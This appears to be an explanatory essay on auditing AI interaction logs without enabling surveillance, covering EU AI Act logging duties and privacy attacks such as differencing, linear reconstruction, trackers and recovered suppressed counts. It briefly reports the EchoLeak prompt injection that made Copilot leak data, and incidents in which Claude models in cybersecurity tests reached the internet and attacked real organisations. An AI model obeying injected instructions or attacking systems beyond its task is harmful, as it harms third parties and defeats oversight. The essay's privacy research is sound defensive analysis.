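# Auditing logs of AI interactions without turning them into a surveillance tool

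## What AI interaction logs record and what auditors ask of them

Companies that offer AI models to the public keep interaction logs, which store prompts, replies, the model's calls to outside tools, and metadata such as the account, the time and the model version. After a model gives dangerous advice or deletes someone's files, the log is often the only detailed evidence of what happened. An audit query is a question about the contents of an interaction log, asked to check the conduct of a model or its provider. The custodian is whoever holds the log and computes answers to these queries, usually the AI provider.

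The log is also a record of people's private lives. Users ask chatbots about symptoms, debts, divorces and legal trouble, often from an account linked to their email address or payment card. A system that answered every question about the log could be used to watch users as easily as to check the model. The practical problem is deciding which questions a custodian can answer without exposing anyone, and under what controls, if any, it should answer the rest.

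### The contents of a log

A log entry for a plain chatbot contains only an account number, a time, a model version, what the user typed and what came back. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper on how to log work shared by people and AI systems, lists the usual contents of current logs as inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. It argues that this is too little for high-risk uses, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what, which a list of system events does not show.

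AI agents leave much longer records. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a browser, an email account or a code compiler. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, describe an agent's activity log as a record of all its inputs and outputs, both for the model and for each piece of software around it. Besides the user's prompt, such a log contains:

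- the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions to the model
- outside material that the agent read, such as web pages and search results
- the reasoning trace, the text in which the model works through a problem before it acts
- the outputs of filters and other safety checks
- metadata: timestamps, user and session identifiers, location, and which component produced the entry

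An agent that sorts a user's inbox copies other people's emails into its log. A search of the log for those people's names would find them even if they had never opened an account with the provider.

How far back a log goes depends on the custodian's deletion policy. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 the AI company Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers "zero data retention", under which the provider stores nothing unless the law requires it. An investigator who starts work more than two months after an incident may find that the relevant conversations no longer exist.

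### Who puts questions to the log

The provider's own safety staff have ready access to the log and use it routinely. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases of malicious operations, including hacking, scams and surveillance, that the company's Threat Intelligence team found and disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In this kind of work, the users are the suspects, and the team has to trace a pattern of behaviour to the accounts behind it.

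Regulators more often focus on the provider, checking how many people a fault affected and whether the company's account of it is true. Courts may order a party to a lawsuit to hand over relevant conversations. Academic researchers look for patterns of use and harm, though their legal right to the data varies by jurisdiction. Police usually already have a suspect and, depending on the country, may need a warrant.

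Some parties need to know much more about a person than others do. A detective starts with a name, for example, which a regulator counting injuries doesn't need.

### Duties to log and report under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires some companies to keep logs and report what goes wrong. Most of these duties concern "high-risk" systems and fall on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work.

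According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime, so that people can spot risks, monitor the system once it is on the market and trace how it functioned. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. It does not say that a chatbot's log must contain full prompts and replies.

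Article 19 (reproduced on activeMind.legal's *Article 19* page) requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) (on the European Commission's *Article 26* page) sets the same minimum for deployers. Both articles cover only logs under the company's control, and other laws, particularly data protection law, can override both. The six-month minimum is still much longer than a 30-day default.

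According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must report a serious incident to the authorities of the member state where it occurred as soon as it has established a causal link to the system, or the reasonable likelihood of one. It must report no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. These rules already imply queries to the log, since a provider needs to know which countries its affected users live in to identify the right authority.

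Few of these duties apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. Legislators delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Provision | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
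| Article 12 | High-risk systems can record events automatically | 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III; 2 August 2028 for regulated products under Annex I |
| Article 19 | Providers keep the logs for at least six months | Same dates |
| Article 26(6) | Deployers keep the logs for at least six months | Same dates |
| Article 73 | Providers report serious incidents within 15, 10 or 2 days | Disputed: 2 August 2026, or the same dates as above |

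Published guides disagree on when Article 73 starts to apply. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, while *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the later dates. The central bank's reading seems better in practice, although the amending regulation, read literally, supports the earlier date because it postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. The rules that decide which systems count as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, and until they apply it is hard to say who the "providers of high-risk AI systems" in Article 73 are. The amended Article 111(2) also supports the later dates. It applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates only if the design changes significantly afterwards, with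 a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities.

Annex III covers areas such as biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and migration. A general chatbot that answers a question about a medicine is probably outside both Annex III and Annex I, unless the provider sells it as something like a medical device. The makers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues quote a 2025 draft of the code of practice for those companies. The draft calls for the chain of events, as far as the company can reconstruct it, and an analysis of root causes, neither of which the company can write without its logs.

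### What investigators say they need

Ezell and colleagues take their method from fields such as aviation, where investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes. They sort the causes of an agent incident into system factors (training data, the system prompt, the surrounding software), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information the agent encountered) and cognitive errors (overlooking or misreading something, choosing badly, carrying out an action wrongly). Then they ask which records would confirm or rule out each cause. In their table, user prompts and outside material help identify contextual factors, while reasoning traces, the model's replies and actions, and metadata help identify causes in all three categories.

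Ezell and colleagues use the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email. An attacker could send a message with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Public notices describe the attack but don't explain why the model complied. It may have mistaken the attacker's text for a request from the user, or it may have recognised that the text came from elsewhere and obeyed anyway, and the fix could differ in the two cases. An investigator couldn't tell which happened from a count of affected users, and Ezell and colleagues write that finding out requires the email itself, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the reasoning trace and the change history of Microsoft's defences.

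They would not include all of this in every incident report. A report could contain a redacted log, while the company keeps the complete one and shows it to investigators on request. They suggest storing logs longer when an agent handles riskier work, such as financial decisions or purchases from a user's account. They also acknowledge that privacy law and confidentiality agreements may stop a company from keeping some logs or sharing them with outsiders, and that no secure infrastructure yet exists for passing logs between organisations.

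The paper is a proposal that works through one vulnerability using public information, so it shows what investigators could use but not how often they would need it. Its case for full transcripts is much stronger than any case for names. The identifiers it proposes that companies store with the logs are anonymised, but sufficient to group the entries from one session. An investigator studying why Copilot obeyed an email has to read the email but doesn't need to know whose inbox it was in, although the text will often reveal that.

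Other questions call for totals. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes causal analysis of a single incident from aggregate analysis, which looks for patterns and recurring causes across many incidents. A fault in a widely used chatbot calls for both kinds of analysis, because the investigator has to explain one bad answer and find out how many people received a similar one.

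### Logs of test runs

Providers also log their models' behaviour in internal tests that involve no members of the public. Searching these logs raises few privacy concerns, and a recent case shows how extensive an investigation can be as a result.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of records from 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models try to break into fictional companies and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The review found three incidents in which a model had reached the open internet through a misconfiguration and broken into real organisations' systems. It began on 23 July 2026, and the company had identified all three incidents by the next day.

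Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts for that search, and that the agent missed a set of them. A fourth incident, from January, was discovered in August while staff were assembling files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

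Reading whole transcripts also changed the diagnosis. In July Anthropic thought that its models had attacked real targets because they mistook their surroundings for a simulation. For the later assessment, its researchers took the results of Claude Mythos 5's actions from a run in which it had uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. They showed these results, one at a time and out of context, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies classified 79% of them as signs of a real system. During the run, the model's output had clearly stated this about 1% of the time. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing its task. The experiment required the complete record and the ability to feed parts of it back into the model, which is good evidence for Ezell and colleagues' claim about what investigators need.

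The tests ran on infrastructure with no access to customer data, so Anthropic could search the logs as widely as it liked, repeat the search when it proved faulty, and give METR wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Some personal data still got into the logs. In one incident the model reached a real company's database with several hundred rows of production data, and Anthropic withheld most of the transcripts to protect the organisations concerned. A custodian should therefore check test logs for personal data before sharing them, even though they contain little of it.

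The same method would work on users' conversations. A program that can find traces of internet access in 481 million transcripts can do the same for any other subject, including an illness or a pregnancy.

### A fictional case and five questions

Suppose an update to a chat service's model introduces an error, and over the following weeks the service gives 4,000 of its 1,000,000 users unsafe dosage instructions for misoprostol. Doctors prescribe misoprostol to protect the stomach from ulcers and also use it for abortion. Some of the 4,000 may be in medical danger. Some live where abortion is a crime, and their questions could be evidence in a prosecution. The log contains each of these conversations, with the account, the time and the model version.

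Once the error comes to light, people bring five questions to the custodian.

| | Question | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | How many users were affected each week? | A series of counts |
| B | Has the weekly number passed 500? | Yes or no |
| C | What kinds of request led to the unsafe answer? | A summary by category |
| D | Which accounts must be warned? | A list of accounts |
| E | Did this named person ask about the drug? | Yes or no, about one person |

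A, B and C are aggregate queries, which means that their answers are counts, rates or summaries over many users. A regulator might use A to judge how serious the fault was, and B to decide whether to step in. The safety team needs C to repair the model, because an error that appears only when people ask about ulcers has a different cause from one that appears in every conversation about the drug. Even A needs careful definition, because a user who received the bad advice in two different weeks is counted in both, so the weekly figures can add up to more than 4,000.

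D and E are record look-ups, which are questions whose answer is one user's record or the identity of the users who match a description. B and E both have a single "yes" or "no" as their final answer, so the length of an answer doesn't indicate how sensitive it is.

Most people would want the custodian to answer D, since users who have an unsafe dose in front of them need to hear about it quickly. E has no such purpose. The person asking might be a police officer, or an employee of the service who is curious about a former partner. Written out as searches, the two look like this:

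```
D:  list accounts where   model version = updated
                    and   reply gives an unsafe dose of misoprostol

E:  list accounts where   account holder = the named person
                    and   prompt mentions misoprostol
```

Searches D and E run over the same log, and the difficult part of both is building software that recognises when people are discussing misoprostol, however they phrase or spell it. Once that software exists, an auditor can turn D into E by changing a couple of conditions.

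The answers to D and E also overlap. Anyone who has the list from D can look for a name on it, and for the 4,000 people listed, the answer to E is almost certainly yes. If the name is missing, the answer to E remains unknown, because the person may have asked before the update or received a safe answer. Removing the version and dose conditions from D resolves this, because the search then returns everyone who ever raised the subject. Conversely, someone who may ask only E, but any number of times, can check all 1,000,000 accounts one by one and build the complete list.

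A surveillance oracle is a query system that lets its user quickly and easily find out whether an identifiable person did or said a given thing. When an employee had to read conversations by hand, asking E about a stranger took effort and made colleagues wonder why. A search that takes seconds removes both deterrents, so a custodian that builds one to warn 4,000 people has built nearly everything a surveillance oracle needs. The software does not separate D from E, so separating them requires limits on who may run it and who receives the list.

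## How answers to aggregate queries reveal individual records

A custodian who refuses all record look-ups and answers only aggregate queries may still reveal individual records. Someone who can ask for several totals can often combine them into the answer to a record look-up, even when no single total identifies a person.

### Differencing

Suppose a man wants the answer to question E about his neighbour. He knows that she lives in the town of Ashby and opened her account on 3 May, and nobody else in Ashby opened one that day. He sends the custodian two aggregate queries:

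```
1:  count users in the county where prompt mentions misoprostol
    answer: 212

2:  the same count, leaving out accounts opened in Ashby on 3 May
    answer: 211
```

The groups in the two queries differ only by the neighbour, so she must have asked about the drug. If both answers had been 212, he would know that she had not. Privacy researchers call this differencing, or subtracting the answers to two overlapping queries to isolate one person. A minimum count, which suppresses answers based on too few people, would not block either answer, since each covers more than 200 people.

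Differencing can also happen by accident. If a public dashboard shows a running total of users who asked about misoprostol, and the total drops by one just after a woman deletes her account, anyone who knows about the deletion can guess that she had asked about the drug.

The natural defence is to add a random error of a few units to each answer. The man might then see 209 and 214, and he would learn very little from the difference. The custodian has to set the size of the errors according to how many questions people can ask.

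### The model of Dinur and Nissim

In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how much error it takes to stop an attacker who asks many questions. In their model, a database holds one secret bit for each of n people: 1 if the person did a certain thing and 0 if not. A query picks a subset of the people and asks for the sum of their bits, which is the number of them who did it. The custodian may give a wrong answer, but never by more than some maximum error M:

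```
| answer  −  sum of the bits in the subset |  ≤  M
```

A reconstruction attack works out individual records from the answers to aggregate queries. When the records are a list of n bits and every answer is within M of the true value, the attacker starts with all 2ⁿ possible lists and discards each one that would make some answer wrong by more than M.

With five people, the attack is short enough to do by hand. Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev and Eli use the chat service, and each person's bit records whether they asked about misoprostol. The attacker knows that any answer may be out by 1 in either direction, and gets four answers:

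| People counted | Answer given | So the true count is |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Carla | 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Ben, Carla, Dev | 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Ana, Ben, Eli | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Ben, Carla, Eli | 0 | 0 or 1 |

If Ben had asked, Ana and Carla could not have, because the counts for Ana, Ben and Eli and for Ben, Carla and Eli are each at most 1. But then the count for Ana, Ben and Carla would be 1, and it is at least 2. So Ben did not ask, and Ana and Carla both did. Dev also asked, because the count for Ben, Carla and Dev is at least 2 and Ben did not ask. Eli did not ask, because Ana did and the count for Ana, Ben and Eli is at most 1.

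The true counts were 2, 2, 1 and 1. All four answers were wrong, and the attacker still recovered all five bits.

The errors in this example happen to leave only one possible list. With other errors, several lists would remain, and the attacker would have to pick one. Dinur and Nissim proved limits on how far any of these lists can be from the truth.

### How much error is enough

*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains two versions of the result. In one, the attacker asks about every possible subset, and any list that the answers don't rule out is wrong about at most 4M people.

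The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a surviving list is wrong about more than 4M people. Then it has either a 0 in place of a 1 for more than 2M people, or a 1 in place of a 0 for more than 2M people. The attacker asked about every group, including whichever of these two is that large. For that group, the true count and the list's count differ by the group's size, which is more than 2M. But the custodian's answer is within M of the true count, and it is also within M of the list's count, or the attacker would have discarded the list. Two numbers within M of the same answer can't be more than 2M apart. The attacker doesn't need to know which group exposes a bad list, because each list is checked against the answers for all groups.

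For a database of 1,000 people and answers that are wrong by up to 50, the attacker gets at least 800 bits right. Errors of that size would already make the answers less useful for statistics. But the attack needs 2ⁿ queries for a database of n people, which is more than a quadrillion for just 50 people.

The other version is much more practical because the attacker needs only some multiple of n queries, each about a randomly chosen subset. But the answers must be more accurate, with M well below the square root of n. The attacker then gets all but about M² of the bits right, up to a constant factor.

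The square root comes from how chance errors accumulate. Suppose a candidate list is wrong about d people. A random subset contains about half of them. Some of these errors raise the list's count relative to the true count and others lower it. Even if the two kinds balance on average, they rarely cancel exactly, just as 100 coin tosses rarely give exactly 50 heads. The typical gap between the two counts is on the order of √d, so with enough random subsets, some will have a gap at least that large. A list remains a candidate only if every gap is at most 2M, so √d is at most a small multiple of M, and d is at most a multiple of M².

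For the chat service's 1,000,000 users, √n is 1,000. A regulator who wants to know how the 4,000 affected users were spread over several weeks could tolerate errors of 100, but errors of 1,000 would obscure most of the weekly figures. Answers accurate enough for the regulator therefore have errors below the √n limit, so an attacker who can ask enough questions could use them to work out individual records.

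Checking all 2ⁿ lists one at a time would still take too long, even with few queries. The attacker can avoid this by using linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy many linear constraints. The attacker lets each person's bit be any number between 0 and 1, finds values that fit all the answers to within M, and rounds each value to 0 or 1. When a few answers are badly wrong and most are nearly right, it helps to find the values that minimize the total error instead.

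Errors larger than √n defeat this attack, but they don't guarantee privacy. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* gives the example of a custodian who discards a random half of the records and estimates every answer from the rest. Full reconstruction fails because the attacker can't recover the bits of people whose records were discarded, but the answers may still reveal everything about the remaining half.

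### Averaging out the noise

Someone can also average out random error by repeating a query, if the custodian draws new error for each answer. If the error has a standard deviation of 4, a single answer is typically out by a few units, but the average of k answers to the same query has a standard deviation of 4/√k. After 400 repeats that is 0.2, and rounding the average to the nearest whole number gives the exact count about 99% of the time. The man who wants to know about his neighbour could repeat both of his queries and subtract as before.

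A custodian can block simple repetition by storing each answer and returning it whenever the same query is repeated, but an attacker can reword the query. If versions are whole numbers, "model version is 7" and "model version is above 6 and below 8" select the same conversations, and a system that compares only the text would treat them as different queries.

An attacker who queries random subsets never repeats a query, so reusing stored answers doesn't stop the attack. Each person belongs to about half of the subsets, so each bit contributes to many answers with separate errors. Fitting a single list of bits to all the answers averages out those errors.

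### The attack on Diffix

*Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (Cohen and Nissim, 2018) reports carrying out this attack on Diffix, a commercial product sold by Aircloak. Diffix let analysts run unlimited counting queries on a sensitive database and added random error to each answer. To prevent analysts from averaging out the error by repeating a question, its designers tied the error to the text of the query and to the set of people it covered. They also restricted operations that would make it easy to phrase one question in many ways. Diffix also suppressed small counts. Aircloak reported that the French data protection authority had evaluated the product and found that it met European criteria for anonymity.

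From December 2017 to May 2018, Aircloak offered prizes of up to $5,000 for successful attacks. Cohen and Nissim chose a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank and tried to find out which loans had a particular status, given only the clients' identification numbers.

Cohen and Nissim's main difficulty was asking about random subsets of clients. Diffix added more error for each condition in a query, so a query that listed 40 clients one by one would have returned mostly noise. They instead used the client number to generate the randomness, multiplying it by a prime and raising the result to a power such as 0.7. A client was in the subset if one digit of the final number passed a simple test, such as being even. With 25 primes, 5 digit positions, 14 powers and 2 tests, they had 3,500 short queries.

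The attack targeted the 73 loans with client numbers between 2000 and 3000. Diffix added error with a standard deviation of 4 to each answer. The linear program correctly recovered the status of all 73 loans, and did the same for three other ranges, with 110, 130 and 142 loans.

In simulations with 100 people and the same level of error, about 1,150 queries were enough for 95% accuracy, and 2,050 for 99%. More error helped the custodian. With 2,550 queries, accuracy fell below 95% once the standard deviation of the error reached 7. Each linear program took less than four seconds to solve on a laptop.

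The researchers had complete copies of the data, as the contest rules allowed, and knew the client numbers in advance. An outside attacker would usually know less. Cohen and Nissim therefore simulated an attack that started with only a range of 100 possible client numbers, 12 of which were in use. It identified 11 of the 12 with no false positives.

*When the signal is in the noise* (2018), which describes a different attack on Diffix, reports that Aircloak responded by restricting the functions analysts could use. This blocked the trick with the digits, but the answers could still be too accurate if someone found another way to form suitable groups.

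### The dispute over the 2010 US census

The largest known reconstruction of individual records used statistics that had already been published, so no attacker chose the queries. The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, many of them for individual census blocks, which can have a single resident. To protect the records, it had swapped some households between places before computing the statistics, and it treated the resulting tables as safe to publish.

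*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023), written largely by current and former Census Bureau staff, tested this assumption using 34 of the 180 published sets of tables. For one block in Yankton, South Dakota, the attack can be done by hand. One table shows only one White resident, another shows that this resident is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that he is not Hispanic. Together, the tables give a record that none of them contains on its own. For larger blocks, the team wrote each published figure as an equation about the unknown records and used software to find whole-number solutions.

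They also calculated how much any two solutions for a block could differ. With ages grouped into 38 bands, only one set of records fits the tables in 70% of inhabited blocks, which have 97 million residents. An attacker can confirm this from public data alone. When the team left out two of the 34 sets of tables, the number of residents in such blocks fell to 83 million, so including those two sets exposed another 14 million people.

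The team then put names to the records by matching them by block, sex and age to databases of names and addresses that the Bureau had bought from marketing companies. They used the reconstructed records to fill in each person's race and ethnicity.

In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) strongly criticized earlier versions of this work because the Bureau had never compared its results with guessing. The Bureau had reported that 46.48% of reconstructed records matched a real resident of the block on age, sex, race and ethnicity. In their simulation, a randomly chosen age and sex matched somebody in the block 52.6% of the time. Giving everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity is correct for 77.8% of people. Multiplying these rates gives 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's figure. They also noted that the match rate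 was higher in large blocks, although reconstruction should work best in small ones.

Muralidhar (2022) argued in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the published tables, and that these reconstructions assign different identities to the same records.

Calculating how far solutions can differ answers Muralidhar's criticism only for the 97 million people in blocks with a single solution. Across the whole country, though, Abowd and colleagues show that at most 20.1% of records could differ between solutions. Much of the apparent failure to match comes from requiring the exact year of age, which most block tables don't give. When the team compared age bands instead, 91.9% of the reconstructed records agreed with the confidential census file.

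Whether the attack beats guessing depends on which people are examined. The table shows what share of each method's claimed identifications were correct when it used the marketing data. The last column covers people who were the only person of their sex and age band in their block, were not of the block's most common race or ethnicity, and lived in a block with only one possible reconstruction.

| Method | Everyone | People who differ from their neighbours |
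|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 41.2% | 95.4% |
| Guess the block's most common race and ethnicity | 45.9% | 3.3% |
| Guess in proportion to the block's population | 39.9% | 20.9% |

Ruggles and Van Riper were right about the national figure, where a simple guess does slightly better than the reconstruction, but that figure is a poor measure of harm. Abowd and colleagues illustrate this with Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7% of residents identified as White in 2020. Anyone can guess that a resident there is White, and the guess would be just as good if she had never filled in the form. Abowd and colleagues count an inference as a breach only if it depends on that person's own answers being in the data. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023), also by Bureau staff, compares ways of measuring risk. It concludes that none meets every reasonable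 requirement, but that comparing what can be inferred with and without a person's answers meets the most.

This matters even more for an interaction log. Only 4,000 of the chat service's 1,000,000 users received the unsafe dosage advice, so guessing "no" for every user would be 99.6% accurate. A reconstruction could expose most of the 4,000 and be only slightly more accurate overall.

Critics also doubt that an attacker could tell the correct records from the wrong ones. Ruggles has written that a private investigator would give up after realising that most of the reconstructed data was incorrect. This is a fair objection to a single reconstruction with nothing to indicate which parts are reliable. However, attackers can work out for themselves which blocks have only one solution, and Dick, Dwork and colleagues developed attacks that rank candidate records by how likely they are to be real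 (*Confidence-ranked reconstruction of census microdata from published statistics*).

Ruggles and Van Riper's remaining argument is that few people would bother to attack the census, because it asks about basic characteristics that are often available elsewhere. This may well be true of the census, but the argument is hard to extend to a record of what people told a chatbot about their health.

For the 2020 census the Bureau switched to differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise. When Abowd and colleagues applied it to the 2010 data, their attack on the most exposed group was right only about 22% of the time. Ruggles (2024), in *When Privacy Protection Goes Wrong*, argues that the new programme failed. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce set a new policy for the Bureau's statistics in an order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026). Dwork (2026) wrote an open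 protest, *An American privacy emergency*, which other researchers co-signed. She says the order forbids adding noise and relies mainly on coarser categories.

Dwork uses an example to show why coarser categories may not be enough to hide individual records. A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The government publishes the number of employees for each town and for each trade, so every total covers two firms. If it also publishes a total for the two publicly owned firms, the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler, anyone can add that to the North Bend total and subtract the bottling total to get twice the number of people who work at the North Bend brewery.

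### Whether interaction logs are exposed to the same attack

The argument that someone could reconstruct secrets from queries to an interaction log rests on five premises:

1. The log reveals a private fact about each user, and a query can count the users for whom it is true.
2. The attacker knows which users each count covers.
3. The queries can pick out many overlapping groups that have little to do with the private fact.
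4. The answers are accurate to well within the square root of the number of users under attack.
5. The attacker gets at least as many answers as there are users under attack, and preferably several times more.

If all five conditions hold, an attacker can work out individual records from the answers. Interaction logs clearly contain private facts, and software that recognises conversations about misoprostol makes those facts countable. Auditors also want accurate answers. The number of answers depends on how the custodian runs the system. A regulator who asks 20 questions about 1,000,000 users gets far too few answers to reconstruct their records. But an attacker can concentrate on a small group, as Cohen and Nissim did with their 73 loans, and then a few thousand answers are enough. Noise that is small compared with a million users may still be large enough to protect a group of 73, so the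 attacker has to find a group large enough that the noise doesn't protect it.

Knowing who is in each count is harder. *Anonymization*, a review of privacy techniques, describes attacks in which the adversary already knows every user's full record except the one sensitive item, and calls this requirement an important practical limitation. According to the review, the census attack was the only known successful linear reconstruction from real statistics that the publisher had chosen in advance. A stranger on the internet would rarely know enough about a chatbot's users to carry out such an attack, but an employer, a school or a member of the custodian's staff might.

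The most common objection is that the attacker in Dinur and Nissim's model can ask about any subset, whereas an auditor has to describe a group by its properties. *Diffix Elm* (2022) presents a later version of the product and defends it on these grounds, noting that its users can't specify which people a count includes.

The attack only needs groups that are random enough, not arbitrary subsets, so the objection is not decisive. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* describes a version in which the attacker never names anyone and tells people apart only by their data. Counts of people who share several ordinary attributes, such as eye colour, hair colour and month of birth, can be enough. The census attackers could not choose their groups and worked with what the Bureau had published.

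An auditor can choose filters much more freely than that. An employer might have 80 staff who use the chat service from the office, and network records of when each of them sent their first and last message of the day. The employer asks how many users at its address raised misoprostol and sent their first message of 4 March in an even-numbered minute. Whether the minute is even has nothing to do with the drug, so the filter selects a nearly random half of the staff, and the employer knows who is in it. Sixty working days give 120 such filters, and combining them in pairs gives another 7,140 groups, more than twice the number of queries in the attack on Diffix.

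Other filters can be used in a similar way. If the provider tries out a new model on a random half of its accounts, filtering by model version selects that random half, and users can often see which version they have. Filtering by place narrows the search to a group that the attacker knows. A filter on wording can split users by whether they ever typed "umbrella", which helps anyone who has seen enough of their other conversations to know who did. Aircloak could protect Diffix by removing mathematical functions that few analysts needed. A custodian can likewise forbid arithmetic on account numbers, but auditors need to filter by time, wording and model version to investigate a faulty update.

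Some kinds of aggregate query are much less dangerous. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* notes that histograms, which sort people into separate bins, and counts of everyone below a cut-off don't support the same attack. A custodian can answer these queries with strong privacy and errors well below √n. Question A, the number of affected users each week, is close to a histogram, although some users fall into more than one bin. The danger grows when auditors can break down the weekly figures by any combination of filters.

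The risk also grows as answers accumulate. If ten auditors each ask 300 questions and publish their results, anyone can feed all 3,000 answers into one linear program. A cap on the total number of queries would make this harder, but it would do little in the case of the man in Ashby, which took only two queries.

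## Why minimum counts and refused queries are not enough

Long before Dinur and Nissim's result, database managers relied on two simpler rules, minimum counts and query refusal, but neither stops someone who plans their queries carefully. Under query refusal, the custodian declines a query if its answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal too much. Both rules leave the remaining answers exact, which suits a regulator who needs to know whether 490 or 510 people received dangerous advice.

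### Getting past a minimum count

A minimum of 10,000 would block both of the queries that the man in Ashby used. But he can get larger groups by choosing any filter that splits the service's 1,000,000 users into two big parts, such as whether they use the phone app:

```
1:  count users where (town = Ashby and account opened = 3 May
                       and prompt mentions misoprostol)
                  or   uses the phone app
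    answer: 620,000

2:  the same count, with "does not use the phone app" in the last line
    answer: 380,001
```

Every user either has the app or doesn't, so if nobody matched the part in brackets, the two answers would add up to 1,000,000. They add up to 1,000,001 because the neighbour matches that part and both queries count her. If the man doesn't know the total number of users, he can find it by asking how many have the app and how many don't.

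This pair of queries would work with any minimum count up to 380,000, and the man can reuse the app filter for anyone else he can describe. Privacy researchers call such a sequence a tracker. *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018), a review of privacy methods for statistics, notes that an attacker can build one with little effort for any small group.

A minimum count also fails when everyone in a large group has the same secret. If 60 people used the chat service from a clinic's address last month, and 60 people at that address asked about misoprostol, both counts pass a minimum of 50, but together they reveal that all 60 users asked about it.

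### Recovering a suppressed count

Suppression can fail even if nobody chooses the queries, because published totals often give away the missing figure. Suppose the custodian breaks down one week's affected users by county and suppresses anything below 10:

| County | Affected users |
|---|---|
| Eastmoor | 61 |
| Westmoor | 48 |
| Hillside | 37 |
| Lakeside | suppressed |
| Total | 149 |

The three visible counties add up to 146, so Lakeside had 3. If the custodian also withholds Hillside's figure, a reader learns only that the two counties had 40 between them. This can still fail when both hidden figures are small. For example, if two figures below 10 add up to 18, each must be 9.

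Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives a similar example from Anthropic Insights, a tool in which Claude sorts users' conversations into groups and outside researchers see only the group descriptions and sizes. The tool drops any group below a minimum size, but if a group of 100 conversations appears as 70% "low" frustration and 29% "medium", the one remaining conversation must have been "high".

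Anthropic treats recovering a suppressed count as a privacy harm only if it leads to one of the four harms in its threat model, a list of the attacks that its data releases should withstand. Those harms are linking an identifiable person to their use of Claude, learning a sensitive fact about them, attributing a fact to a small identifiable group, and exposing an organisation's private activity.

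That is reasonable for the example. The figures don't identify who was frustrated, and an outsider can't tell whose conversations are in the data, because each study used its own random sample of about 250,000 conversations. The subtraction also works only because the group is small. In a group of 10,000, percentages rounded to whole numbers would leave anywhere from 0 to 200 conversations unaccounted for. In an earlier release, according to Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026), the label "not_classified" covers both conversations filtered out for privacy and those the system could not classify, so subtraction gives only their combined number.

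However, a general exemption for recovered counts fits poorly with the standard that Anthropic says it applies. The threat model adopts three criteria from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board, or EDPB (2026), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. One criterion is that nobody can isolate a single record, and a count of one isolates a record. According to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), isolating a record creates a risk of identification that needs further analysis. The law firm Freshfields notes that the criterion on inference covers cases where group statistics reveal something about an outlier. The custodian should therefore check each recovered count, although such a count is not automatically a breach.

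In an audit of the dosage error, more of these checks would find a real problem. The regulator needs figures for all affected users, so the data includes everyone who used the service. Question A also covers the same population every week. Anthropic says it would reconsider its view on combining studies if it ran several on one sample or followed users over time.

The people reading the figures may also know who is in a group. Suppose an employer knows which 80 employees use the service, and the figures show that 79 of them did not ask about misoprostol, which means one did. A similar gap in the breakdown by department reveals where that person works, and a breakdown by age may then identify them. Anthropic accepts that an attack can succeed without narrowing the candidates to one person, and that the acceptable number of candidates depends on the subject. It considers narrowing a group to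 20 people much worse if they want advice on ending a relationship than if they like swimming.

### Checking each query against earlier answers

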